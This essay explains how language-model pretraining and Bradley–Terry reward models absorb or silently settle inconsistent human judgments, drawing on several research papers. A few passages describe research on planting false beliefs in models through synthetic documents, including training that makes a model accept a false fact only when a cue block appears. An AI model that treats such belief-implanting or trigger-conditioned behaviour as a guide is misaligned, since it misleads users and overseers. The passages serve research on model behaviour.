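The cross-entropy loss is the model's average logarithmic penalty per word of training text. Training tries to make it as small as possible.

The same words often occur many times with different continuations. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother" might follow. He therefore groups the positions by context, meaning the text that comes before the predicted word. In slightly simplified notation, the loss is

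*L* = −∑ π(*c*) *p*(*w* | *c*) log *q*(*w* | *c*),

where the sum runs over every context *c* and every possible next word *w*. Here π(*c*) is the share of positions at which *c* occurs, *p*(*w* | *c*) is how often *w* follows *c* in the training text, and *q*(*w* | *c*) is the probability the model gives to *w* after *c*.

This loss is the sum of the text's entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropy measures how unpredictable the writers' words are even to someone who knows all the frequencies, and no model can reduce it. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only if *q*(*w* | *c*) = *p*(*w* | *c*) for every word in every context. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the conditional frequencies.

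Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that writers answer "yes" in a certain context with frequency *p*, and that the model gives "yes" a probability of *q*. The average penalty is −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*). Its slope is −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* = *p*, where the penalty is lowest. If *p* is 0.6, the penalty (using natural logarithms) is 0.673 at *q* = 0.6, 0.693 at *q* = 0.5 and 0.984 at *q* = 0.9. It grows without limit as *q* approaches 1, so a model that became certain of the majority answer would do much worse than one that stayed at 60 per cent.

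The loss is a sum with one term for each context. Each term depends only on the frequencies and probabilities for that context, so no term compares answers across contexts. If writers nearly always agree that tables are rables in one context, and nearly always deny that red things are rables in another, the loss is lowest when the model does both. A model that gave up one of the two principles to be consistent would have a higher loss whenever a writer relied on that principle.

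Real models only approximate this minimum. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that matching the training distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data. Most long stretches of text occur only once, so a model has to use similar contexts to estimate how often each word comes next, and what it learns from one context changes its predictions in others. This could reduce some contradictions, but only as a side effect of generalising. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained predictor will make certain errors even if its training text contains none, and they expect more errors when the text contains mistakes.

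### Two halves of a contradiction

Writers usually notice and delete a contradiction within a single sentence, but one split across documents is much more likely to survive.

Many language models learn from Wikipedia, where some statements contradict others. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 3.3 per cent of the facts in the English edition contradict another statement there, with a margin of 1.7 points either way. The researchers drew 700 facts at random and used an AI system to search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. The system flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed that 23 of them were contradicted. In one case, Wikipedia gives 1515 as the year François de Bourbon-Montpensier received a French title, but a table in an article about the title dates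 its creation to 1492.

Eight experienced editors also looked for contradictions in articles known to contain several. They found 64.7 per cent more per hour with the system's help than with search engines and other tools of their choice. So even people looking for contradictions miss many when they have to find the conflicting claim in a different article.

Most contradictions in Wikipedia are ordinary mistakes. More than half are numerical discrepancies, such as a date that is wrong by one year, which an editor could fix by looking up the right figure. Conflicting principles for a value term would be harder to remove, because neither principle looks like an error. A charity's newsletter may say that the world is better when more people get to live happy lives. A novelist may describe a vast, crowded planet whose inhabitants find life barely worth living, and assume that our world is better.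 Most readers accept what each writer says, and neither writer has any reason to mention the other's principle.

Survey answers can be inconsistent in the same way. In experiments by Caviola and colleagues, participants said that adding happy people is good in general, but often preferred the smaller population when they compared two civilisations. A model trained on such answers would learn to predict the principle after general questions and conflicting verdicts after particular cases.

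Papers on population ethics are an exception because they set out the principles together and show that they conflict. A good predictor learns this too, so it will probably describe the conflict when continuing a paper on the Repugnant Conclusion, but probably not when continuing a charity newsletter. Reproducing human usage therefore includes the ability to explain the inconsistency in the few contexts where people usually do so.

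### Red tables at 60 and 30 per cent

Suppose a community has two rules for the word "rable", that it applies to tables and that it does not apply to red things. People call a red table a rable 60 per cent of the time when talking about furniture, but only 30 per cent of the time when talking about colour, because they are then thinking of the rule about red things. The training text contains equal amounts of each kind of talk.

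A model that can tell the two kinds of talk apart minimises its loss by giving "rable" a probability of 60 per cent in the first and 30 per cent in the second. If it can't, it has to use a single probability for both, and the best one is the average, 45 per cent.

The first model predicts better, with an average penalty of 0.642 for each verdict on a red table, against 0.688 for the second model. Training therefore pushes a model to pick up the effect of context, and so to treat the same table differently in different conversations. But the difference is only 0.046 per verdict, and verdicts on red tables would be a tiny part of the text. A small model, or one trained on few such conversations, might never learn the effect.

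The same figures could come from disagreement between speakers. Perhaps 60 per cent of the people who talk about furniture always call red tables rables, and the other 40 per cent never do. The first verdict in a conversation would then have the same probabilities as in a community where everyone wavers. But someone in the divided community who has called one red table a rable will certainly call the next one a rable too, whereas someone who wavers independently each time still has a 60 per cent chance of doing so, which drops to 30 per cent once the conversation turns to colour. A model that takes account of what a speaker said earlier will therefore learn different predictions from the two communities, even though the overall frequencies are the same.

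### From probabilities to answers

A language model produces probabilities, and a further step turns them into an answer. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always gives the most likely answer. Another method, sampling, gives an answer with a probability of 60 per cent 60 per cent of the time. The choice of method makes a large difference to the two models of "rable".

| Who is answering | Calls a red table "rable" in talk about furniture | Calls a red table "rable" in talk about colour |
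|---|---|---|
| The community | 60% | 30% |
| Model that uses the context, sampling | 60% | 30% |
| Model that uses the context, likeliest answer | 100% | 0% |
| Model that ignores the context, sampling | 45% | 45% |
| Model that ignores the context, likeliest answer | 0% | 0% |

When the model that uses the context always gives its most likely answer, it contradicts itself more sharply than the community does. It labels every red table a rable when the topic is furniture, and none when the topic is colour. Under the same rule, the model that ignores the context always outputs "not rable" for a red table. Someone who tested it only on red tables would conclude that it used the word consistently, although its probabilities are close to an even split.

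A model can seem to use a term consistently even if it has learned the community's inconsistent usage perfectly. If the community said "rable" 45 per cent of the time in talk about furniture and 30 per cent in talk about colour, the most likely answer would be "not rable" in both. The model's probabilities would still reflect the variation, but a user who saw only the answers couldn't detect it.

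The settlement may also be incomplete. If nearly everyone agrees, when asked in general terms, that every table is a rable, both models will learn to give that answer too, because the general question is a different context from a question about a particular red table. The second model would then give contradictory answers, that no red table is a rable and that every table is one. For the silent settlement to be complete, it would also have to answer "no" to the general question. Greedy decoding produces that answer only if speakers reject the general principle more often than they accept it.

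### Training on right and wrong answers

These conclusions are about an ideal predictor. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested what real ones do by training language models from scratch on mathematical problems with contradictory solutions. The main set had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each appearing once with a correct derivation and once with a false one.

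The false derivations contained either random or coherent errors. Random errors followed no pattern, so 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* might become 2*x* + 11 in one problem, and the next problem might contain an unrelated error. Coherent errors applied one false rule to every problem of a given type, such as always expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c*.

The usual way to measure what such a model has learned is to compare the probability of the correct answer with that of one false answer. Krestnikov argues that this comparison is biased. Suppose that half of a model's probability is on the correct answer and the other half is spread evenly over ten possible errors. The correct answer then beats any single error by ten to one, although the model has merely matched the frequencies. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the false answers that the error generator could have produced:

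share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(false) over every possible false answer).

Each problem appeared once with a correct answer and once with a false one, so a model that reproduces these frequencies scores exactly 50 per cent, however many forms the errors can take. The table gives the results for models of four sizes, measured by number of parameters (adjustable settings). The last column shows how often the correct answer beat the one false answer in the training text when the errors were random.

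| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, coherent errors | Correct answer wins the pairwise comparison, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct answers received 59.0 per cent of the probability when the errors were random, nine points more than frequency matching predicts. The figure was 59.4 per cent on a second set of problems. The effect looks much larger in the pairwise comparison.

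Small models put some probability on answers that never appeared in training, so their low scores don't mean that they favoured errors. In a related test with no errors in the training text, the largest model put 99.7 per cent of the relevant probability on the correct answers, while the smallest put 64.1 per cent. On the second set of problems, the advantage for correct answers appeared in models with 12 million parameters or more.

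With coherent errors, the correct answers had no advantage at any size. Their share was slightly below 50 per cent because the false answers were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When the answers to a problem were the same length, the share was between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent. Krestnikov also replaced names consistently throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs didn't favour the originals either.

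A separate experiment was the one exception. It used a single false rule that added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a derivation and left everything else correct. The figure for correct answers was 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 per cent at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so it isn't yet clear which properties of a false rule let it survive training.

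When one answer was more common than the other, the models tended to favour the more common one. If 60 per cent of the solutions followed a coherent false rule, the smallest model gave the false answer the higher probability in 72 per cent of pairs. At 80 per cent, it did so in 90 per cent of pairs. Always giving the most likely answer similarly turns a moderate majority in the text into a larger one in the output.

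### When the model can predict which error comes next

Another of Krestnikov's experiments is closer to the case of "rable", in which the topic of conversation helps to predict which rule people follow. The false answers in the training text came from a fixed set of about 17 or 18 for each problem, and the method of choosing among them varied. In one version, the choice depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, which a model could learn. In other versions, it depended on two or three digits, or on a calculation involving all the numbers, which none of the models learned. These are the results for a model with 474 million parameters, tested on new problems.

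| How the training text chose the false answer | Share for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By one digit | 43.4% |
| By two digits | 49.2% |
| By three digits | 48.8% |
| By a calculation on all the numbers | 54.8% |

The correct answers had an advantage only when the model couldn't predict which false answer would come next. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast between random and one-digit errors.

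The models did not necessarily come to prefer the false system. In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still had 65.1 per cent of the probability when compared only with the false answer that the digit selected. Its share fell below 50 per cent only when the other false answers were included. The model may have been less sure of the arithmetic, and Krestnikov did not keep data that could rule this out. The models in the two conditions also saw different problems.

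An earlier version of the paper made stronger claims, based on the idea that training compresses text and so favours whichever system of answers has the shorter description. Krestnikov has withdrawn three of them. The first was that correct answers gain more when the false system takes longer to describe. When the number of false rules rose from one to two, the share of pairwise comparisons that correct answers won rose from 47 to 79 per cent, but their share of the total probability stayed at about 48 per cent. They won more comparisons because the false probability was split between two answers. The second claim was that coherent errors do better than chance, but this was an effect of length. The third was that the advantage over random errors exists at every model size.

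Splitting also matters for greedy decoding. If a model gives 40 per cent to one answer and 10 per cent to each of six others, its most likely answer is the first, even though the others total 60 per cent. Among Krestnikov's largest models in the main experiment, those trained with random errors solved 52.8 per cent of test problems when they gave their most likely answer, against 35.5 per cent for those trained with coherent errors. Splitting may explain part of that gap. Moral language could produce a similar effect. If 40 per cent of writers say simply that lying is wrong and the others each name a different exception, the model's most likely answer will be that lying is wrong, with no exception, though most of the writers would add one.

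### Other experiments with contradictory text

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked inside models that had learned contradictory facts. They wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people and gave half of them a second biography that differed in one detail, such as the university the person attended. They trained four existing models, with one to four billion parameters each, on these texts. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on a version of the texts without the conflicting biographies.

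A language model computes its prediction in a series of layers, and researchers can read a provisional prediction after each one. In GPT-2 XL, both copies became steadily more confident up to layer 40 of 48. After that, the copy trained on consistent biographies became even more confident, while the other became uncertain and moved probability to rival answers. All four models followed this pattern. Pham and colleagues found no general mechanism for handling conflicts, and suggest that separate parts of the network may store the competing facts. If so, the models had learned both claims without reconciling them. But the researchers' interventions worked much less well on real facts that are disputed or change over time, so those facts may be stored differently.

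A much larger model can also give incompatible answers in different contexts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3, a chat model with 70 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of artificial documents that took a false claim for granted. One claim was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Afterwards the model used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the text, the model identified the law as false. Its answers seem to have followed the new documents in the first context and its original training in the second. With more plausible falsehoods, such as an invented detail about Roman concrete, the model usually failed to find the error even when asked to look for it.

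Researchers can also produce this dependence on purpose. In *Believe It or Not*, the model was meant to treat the false claims as true in every context, but *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents that each follow a block of text stating the false fact. The model learns to treat the fact as true when the block is present. This worked better than stating the fact to a model without this training, though the trained model still gave up the false fact when someone argued with it over several turns.

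However, what a model learns in one context can affect its output in others. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, all written from one belief about the self, such as being incapable. The models then chose replies that fitted the belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often in parts of a questionnaire that covered other things, such as memory and ways of coping. Mixing in reactions written from a second belief weakened the effect. So a principle that people state mainly in one kind of text may influence a model's verdicts in another, and two competing principles may limit each other's influence.

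The order of training can matter as well. A model trained on one version of a fact and then another may not reproduce their overall frequencies, even though the loss is averaged over the whole text. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports a test in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a second phase of training on altered facts. For facts it had not memorised beforehand, it gave the altered answer in 55.6 per cent of cases and the correct one in 7.1 per cent. In the other 37.2 per cent it gave neither, which looks more like a failure to settle on a version than like reproduction.

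### From arithmetic to "better"

Krestnikov's result for coherent errors is the most relevant to value terms. If "better" is an inconsistent term, its conflicting principles resemble coherent rules more than random slips. "It is better if everyone is better off" gives predictable verdicts across many cases, and so does "a world of superb lives is better than a world of lives barely worth living". Training on text alone gave correct mathematics no advantage over most rules that were coherent but wrong, so the same kind of training probably would not remove one of two moral principles that are both common in the text. It might still reduce the influence of careless verdicts that follow no principle.

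The one-digit experiment suggests that a model can learn cues that predict which rule a writer will follow. For "better", these cues might include whether a question is general or about a particular case, and whether it mentions an existing population or one that somebody could create. If the cues are easy to learn, the model's verdicts should change with them, much as people's do.

But the two cases differ greatly. Krestnikov's models were small, and the paper makes no claims about commercial ones. Nearly all of its evidence comes from mathematics, where one of the two systems was correct and the experimenter knew which. The contradictory answers also followed identical problems equally often, whereas people rarely state conflicting moral principles in the same setting or with equal frequency. If one principle is much more common, its frequency alone could make a model's most likely answers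 follow it almost everywhere.

Text about values also contains arguments in which writers test one principle against another, which may affect what a model learns. In a further experiment, Krestnikov added steps that checked the results of a coherent false rule against another area of mathematics. Correct answers then won 70.9 per cent of pairwise comparisons in the smallest models and 60.5 per cent in the largest, compared with about half without the checks. Krestnikov didn't measure the correct answers' share of the total probability here, so this result is weaker evidence than the others. Still, it suggests that models may favour a false rule less when the text shows its consequences. Moral philosophy shows the consequences of conflicting principles, but it makes up very little of what people write, and philosophers disagree about which principle to reject.

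Writers also try not to contradict themselves within a single text. A good predictor should learn this habit along with the conflicting principles, so that once it has called Z better than A, it tends to keep ranking Z above A for the rest of the conversation. The contradiction would then appear only between conversations. A tester who asked every question in one conversation might get fairly consistent answers, then get different but equally consistent answers in a new conversation that began with another question.

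## How fitting a single score settles the inconsistency without notice

A text predictor can keep both sides of a contradiction, because its training never compares its answers across contexts. The reward model in the next stage of training is more constrained, because it gives each answer a single number, and numbers always form a consistent ranking. If most people prefer world A+ to A, Z to A+, and A to Z, no set of scores can match all three preferences. Fitting scores to these choices still produces a ranking of the three worlds, and nothing in the scores indicates that the choices conflicted.

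### The Bradley–Terry model

Developers usually fit reward models with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option *i* has a score *r*(*i*), and the chance that people prefer *i* to *j* depends only on the difference between their scores:

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = σ(*r*(*i*) − *r*(*j*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*t*)).

The logistic function σ turns a score difference of 0 into a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 into 73 per cent and a difference of 2 into 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, using the same logarithmic penalty as in text prediction.

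The formula predicts a majority for A+ over A only if *r*(A+) is greater than *r*(A), and for Z over A+ only if *r*(Z) is greater than *r*(A+). If it predicts both, *r*(Z) must be greater than *r*(A), so it must also predict a majority for Z over A. A loop in which a majority prefers each option to the next is called a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that some set of scores puts every pair in the order the majority prefers if and only if there are no such cycles.

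The restriction applies only to answers to the same request, because a reward model scores an answer together with the request. If one user asks whether A or A+ is better, and another asks whether A or Z is better, the reward model can score "A+" higher in the first case and "A" higher in the second. The worlds have to be ranked on one scale only when they are all possible answers to a single question, such as "Which of these three futures should we aim for?" So this stage of training could settle the answer to the three-way question and leave the contradictory answers to the pairwise questions in place.

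### Fitting the three worlds

Suppose annotators compare two answers to the open question at a time, each recommending a different world, and choose the better one. In this invented example, 80 per cent choose A+ over A, 70 per cent choose Z over A+, and 75 per cent choose A over Z. Each pair comes up equally often.

At the best fit, the number of wins that the model predicts for each option equals the number it actually had. If each world meets each of the others once, the average numbers of wins are:

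- A: 0.20 + 0.75 = 0.95
- A+: 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.10
- Z: 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.95

A and Z have the same total, so they get the same score, which we can set to 0. A+ then has the same chance of beating each of them. Those two chances must add up to its total of 1.10 wins, so each is 55 per cent, and its score is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. These scores also match the totals for A and Z, since 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95.

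| Judgment | Annotators who agree | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A+ is better than A | 80% | 55% |
| Z is better than A+ | 70% | 45% |
| A is better than Z | 75% | 50% |

The fit reverses the second judgment and erases the third. It puts A+ first, although 70 per cent of annotators prefer Z to A+.

### Comparing one pair more often

Now suppose the annotators compare A with A+ three times as often as the other pairs, and answer as before. A's wins become 3 × 0.20 + 0.75 = 1.35, A+'s become 3 × 0.80 + 0.30 = 2.70, and Z's stay at 0.95. Solving the equations numerically gives scores of 0 for A, 0.30 for Z and 0.81 for A+. These scores reproduce the totals:

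- A: 3σ(−0.81) + σ(−0.30) = 3 × 0.308 + 0.426 = 1.35
- A+: 3σ(0.81) + σ(0.51) = 3 × 0.692 + 0.625 = 2.70
- Z: σ(0.30) + σ(−0.51) = 0.574 + 0.375 = 0.95

Z now beats A at 57 per cent. If the annotators instead compare A with Z three times as often, the totals are 2.45 for A, 1.10 for A+ and 1.45 for Z. The scores are 0 for Z, 0.50 for A+ and 0.59 for A:

- A: 3σ(0.59) + σ(0.09) = 3 × 0.643 + 0.522 = 2.45
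- A+: σ(−0.09) + σ(0.50) = 0.478 + 0.622 = 1.10
- Z: 3σ(−0.59) + σ(−0.50) = 3 × 0.357 + 0.378 = 1.45

A then beats Z at 64 per cent.

In the most extreme case, nobody compares A with Z. The remaining two judgments don't conflict, so the model fits them perfectly. The odds are 4 to 1 for A+ over A and 7 to 3 for Z over A+. The formula multiplies them to get odds of 28 to 3 for Z over A, or 90 per cent.

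| Comparisons in the data | Fitted order, best first | Prediction for A and Z |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | A+, then A and Z tied | 50% each |
| A and A+ three times as often | A+, Z, A | Z wins 57% |
| A and Z three times as often | A, A+, Z | A wins 64% |
| A and Z never | Z, A+, A | Z wins 90% |

The annotators' opinions are the same in every row, and 75 per cent of them prefer A to Z. The rows differ only in which pairs the developer chose to show them, so the learned ranking may be arbitrary.

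*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the training loss is a constant plus the misfit on each pair, weighted by how often that pair occurs in the data. When the scores can't match every pair, training fits the pairs that annotators compare most often more closely, at the expense of the rest.

### The rankings that keep two of the three judgments

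Three worlds can be ranked in six ways, ignoring ties. Three of these rankings contradict one of the annotators' judgments, and the other three contradict two. One way to choose a ranking is to add up the percentages of annotators who disagree with it on each of the three pairs, and pick the ranking with the lowest total.

| Ranking, best first | Judgment it gives up | Disagreement over A and A+, A+ and Z, A and Z |
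|---|---|---|
| A+, A, Z | Z is better than A+ | 20 + 70 + 25 = 115 |
| Z, A+, A | A is better than Z | 20 + 30 + 75 = 125 |
| A, Z, A+ | A+ is better than A | 80 + 30 + 25 = 135 |

Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the least disagreement. Here that is the first ranking, because the judgment it contradicts has the smallest majority. The rule therefore puts A above Z, while the Bradley–Terry fit to the same data ties them.

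The fits to unequal data are further from the annotators' judgments. The rankings "A+, Z, A" and "A, A+, Z" each contradict two of the three judgments, with total disagreements of 165 and 175. Kemeny's rule still chooses "A+, A, Z" in both cases, even if the extra comparisons count three times. The reward model can therefore produce a consistent ranking that matches fewer of the judgments than another consistent ranking would, because it is trained to predict percentages rather than to preserve majorities.

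Kemeny's rule is impractical for long lists, though. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that finding the rule's best ranking is computationally intractable in general, whereas fitting scores is easy.

### Borda count

When every pair is equally likely to come up, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, a simple voting rule. An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating the others, which is 55 per cent for A+ and 47.5 per cent each for A and Z. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry training with unlimited data always ranks options this way.

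They studied "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not part of the model's input. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. The annotators' incomes affect their choices, but the reward model has no access to those incomes. The principle an annotator has in mind while comparing two worlds is also hidden from the reward model.

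Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on a dataset in which some labels reward helpfulness and others reward harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the data by the opposite standard, so that a model could not infer the standard from the request. They then gave reward models 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to requests designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. A reward model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4 per cent of pairs, one trained on harmlessness alone in 3.7 per cent, and one trained on both in 25.1 per cent. Training on both produced a compromise between the two standards without any instruction about how to weigh them.

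One proposed remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version the range is a bell curve. The visible text explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. A developer who saw this drop would know that something outside the text was affecting the labels. The bell-curve version still can't represent a cycle of preferences, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, but it could at least help developers notice the inconsistency.

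### Disagreement can also produce a cycle

Pooled data can contain a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose three annotators each hold a different one of the rankings in the table above. Two of them prefer A+ to A, two prefer A to Z, and two prefer Z to A+, which makes a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that if annotators' consistent rankings vary randomly in a certain way, such cycles are almost inevitable with at least three annotators and many possible answers.

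But the percentages can sometimes rule out this explanation. A consistent person can hold at most two of the three judgments, so if everyone were consistent, the three percentages would add up to at most 200. Here they add up to 225. If the same people judged all three pairs, at least a quarter of them must have made all three judgments, which cannot all be true if "better" is transitive. The same holds approximately if the developer randomly assigned different people to each pair.

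When the sum is 200 or less, you can't distinguish inconsistent annotators from consistent ones who disagree from the percentages alone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference training, cites a related proof about annotators with different tastes. It shows that identifying the hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more answers, because comparisons of two at a time are not enough.

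### Why the conflict is hard to notice

With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted model's average penalty on the three worlds is 0.690. Tossing a coin would give 0.693, and a model that could output the true percentages would get 0.558. The fitted scores therefore capture almost nothing of the annotators' quite strong preferences. But a developer who looked only at the 0.690 could not tell why it was so high. Annotators with weak but consistent preferences, who chose A+ over each of the other worlds 55 per cent of the time and were evenly split between A and Z, would produce exactly the same penalty.

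In the theorem by Pukdee and colleagues, the constant part of the loss is the annotators' unpredictability, which the developer doesn't know. Questions like this one would also be rare in the data. If one comparison in a thousand concerned the three worlds, the conflict would raise the average loss by about 0.0001.

A developer could find the problem by comparing the predicted and actual percentages for each pair, but this requires several annotators per pair. The developer could also train a second model that can represent cycles and check whether it predicts new choices better than the first.

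Users can't see the conflict in the final answers either. In theory, training the language model on these scores multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*^(*r*/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model recommended each world a third of the time and β is 0.1, the small advantage of A+, 0.20 points, becomes a factor of 7.4, and the trained model recommends A+ in 79 per cent of its answers. As β approaches zero, that share approaches 100 per cent. A user would see a steady preference for A+ and no sign that most annotators preferred Z to it.

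### Measuring the cyclic part

Jiang and colleagues show how to split a set of comparisons into a part that scores can explain and a part that they can't, using a method called Hodge decomposition. It can start from the log-odds of each preference, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of people who hold it. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between two scores. The differences around the triangle from A to A+ to Z and back to A must add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once.

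For the three worlds, they add up to 1.39 + 0.85 + 1.10 = 3.33 (with rounding). Jiang and colleagues call this sum the curl. The least-squares scores leave an error of 1.11, a third of the curl, on each side of the triangle.

| Judgment | Log-odds | Explained by scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ is better than A | 1.39 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| Z is better than A+ | 0.85 | −0.26 | 1.11 |
| A is better than Z | 1.10 | −0.01 | 1.11 |

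When the numbers are squared and added, the cyclic part accounts for 96 per cent of the total. Jiang and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of this kind with every ranking, as a "certificate of reliability". Publishing one with a reward model would disclose the conflict that a single score hides.

The method also separates cycles among three options from cycles that appear only in longer loops. Food lovers' combined preferences might form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first. The ranking is then reliable between the groups but not within them. But missing comparisons can hide a cycle completely. If nobody compares A with Z, the other two judgments fit a set of scores exactly and the certificate is perfect.

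Preference data can have a cyclic part without containing an actual cycle, as *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) explains. If 80 per cent prefer A+ to A, 70 per cent prefer Z to A+ and 55 per cent prefer Z to A, the majorities fit the ranking "Z, A+, A". But Bradley–Terry scores that matched the first two figures would predict 90 per cent for the third, so the data still have a cyclic part. These preferences are only weakly transitive by the definitions in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026). They would be moderately transitive if the third figure were at least 70 per cent, the smaller of the other two, and strongly transitive if it were at least 80 per cent, the larger.

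### Models that can represent cycles

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) presents one alternative, the General Preference Model, which gives each answer a position in a multidimensional space instead of a single score. In two dimensions, it in effect places the answers on a circle, where each one is preferred to those less than half a turn behind it. The log-odds that one answer is preferred to another are a constant times the sine of the angle between them. With a constant of 1.39, and angles of about 90 degrees from A to A+, 142 from A+ to Z and 128 from Z back to A, the model reproduces all three of the annotators' percentages.

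But no point on a circle can represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. Suppose a fourth answer recommends a world that everyone prefers to A, A+ and Z. To beat all three, it would have to be less than half a turn ahead of each, which is impossible because they are spread around the whole circle. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that more dimensions help in some cases but that, for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle for which such an answer can't be represented. They therefore add an ordinary score to the circular part, much as Hodge decomposition splits the data in two.

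The researchers tested the combined model on artificial data with three answers in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. It learned faster than a four-dimensional General Preference Model and ended up more accurate, while a two-dimensional one failed to learn the cycle. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the gains were small. With a language model of 2 billion parameters as the base, the combined model scored 57.6 per cent, against 55.9 for Bradley–Terry and 56.4 for the better General Preference Model. With 8 billion parameters, it scored 71.0 per cent, against 70.1 for both of the others. The researchers also found signs that the circular part had learned some of the ordinary ranking, so the two parts were not cleanly separated.

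A model of the annotators' cycle still doesn't determine which answer to give. Several methods treat the problem as a game between two copies of the language model, in which a copy wins if people prefer its answer to the other's. At the Nash equilibrium, neither copy can do better by changing its strategy. Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium mixes several answers exactly when no single answer beats all the others. For the three worlds, the equilibrium is to answer Z 40 per cent of the time, A+ 33 per cent and A 27 per cent. Against this mixture, each world wins exactly half of its comparisons. For A, the calculation is 0.33 × 0.20 + 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.50.

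Unlike the Bradley–Terry fit, this result doesn't depend on how often annotators compare each pair, provided there are enough comparisons to estimate every percentage. But users would get different recommendations on different occasions for no visible reason. The model would seem indecisive to them, although the proportions come from people's judgments. It would not mention the conflict in those judgments unless its developers also trained it to.

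In practice, the cycle may have less influence than the theory suggests. Huang and colleagues train their language model in rounds, starting with the ordinary scores and gradually adding the circular part. With their main setting, the circular part has no weight in the first round and 42 per cent of its full weight in the third, the last they report. The resulting model won 46.8 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, compared with 40.9 per cent after Bradley–Terry training. GPT-4-Turbo judged the comparisons, and nobody tested whether the model's value judgments had become more like people's.

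### How common cycles are in real data

Most tests of these models use cycles that researchers constructed. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* started from answers with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and changed which quality decided the winner from one comparison to the next. The first answer might beat the second on honesty, the second beat the third on helpfulness, and the third beat the first on honesty. The test shows that a model can learn a cycle, but not that annotators produce many.

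Existing measurements suggest that cycles may be uncommon, at least where values are not at stake. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences among AI-generated graphics, counts Condorcet cycles for nine criteria. Random rankings would produce a cycle in 21.1 per cent of cases. The actual rate was at or below that for all nine criteria, and significantly below for four. This suggests that designers share a weak common ranking, with much individual variation, rather than belonging to factions with opposed tastes.

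Researchers also look for cycles in the verdicts of language models that act as judges. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, examine whether such judges are transitive when they compare long answers to questions, and whether they favour an answer for its length or position. Favouring whichever answer comes first could itself produce cycles, so *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) varied the order of the answers when it tested LLaMA-3 models for cycles. None of this work measures how often people's moral judgments form cycles. Even if the overall rate is low, cycles could be frequent on a few topics, such as population ethics.

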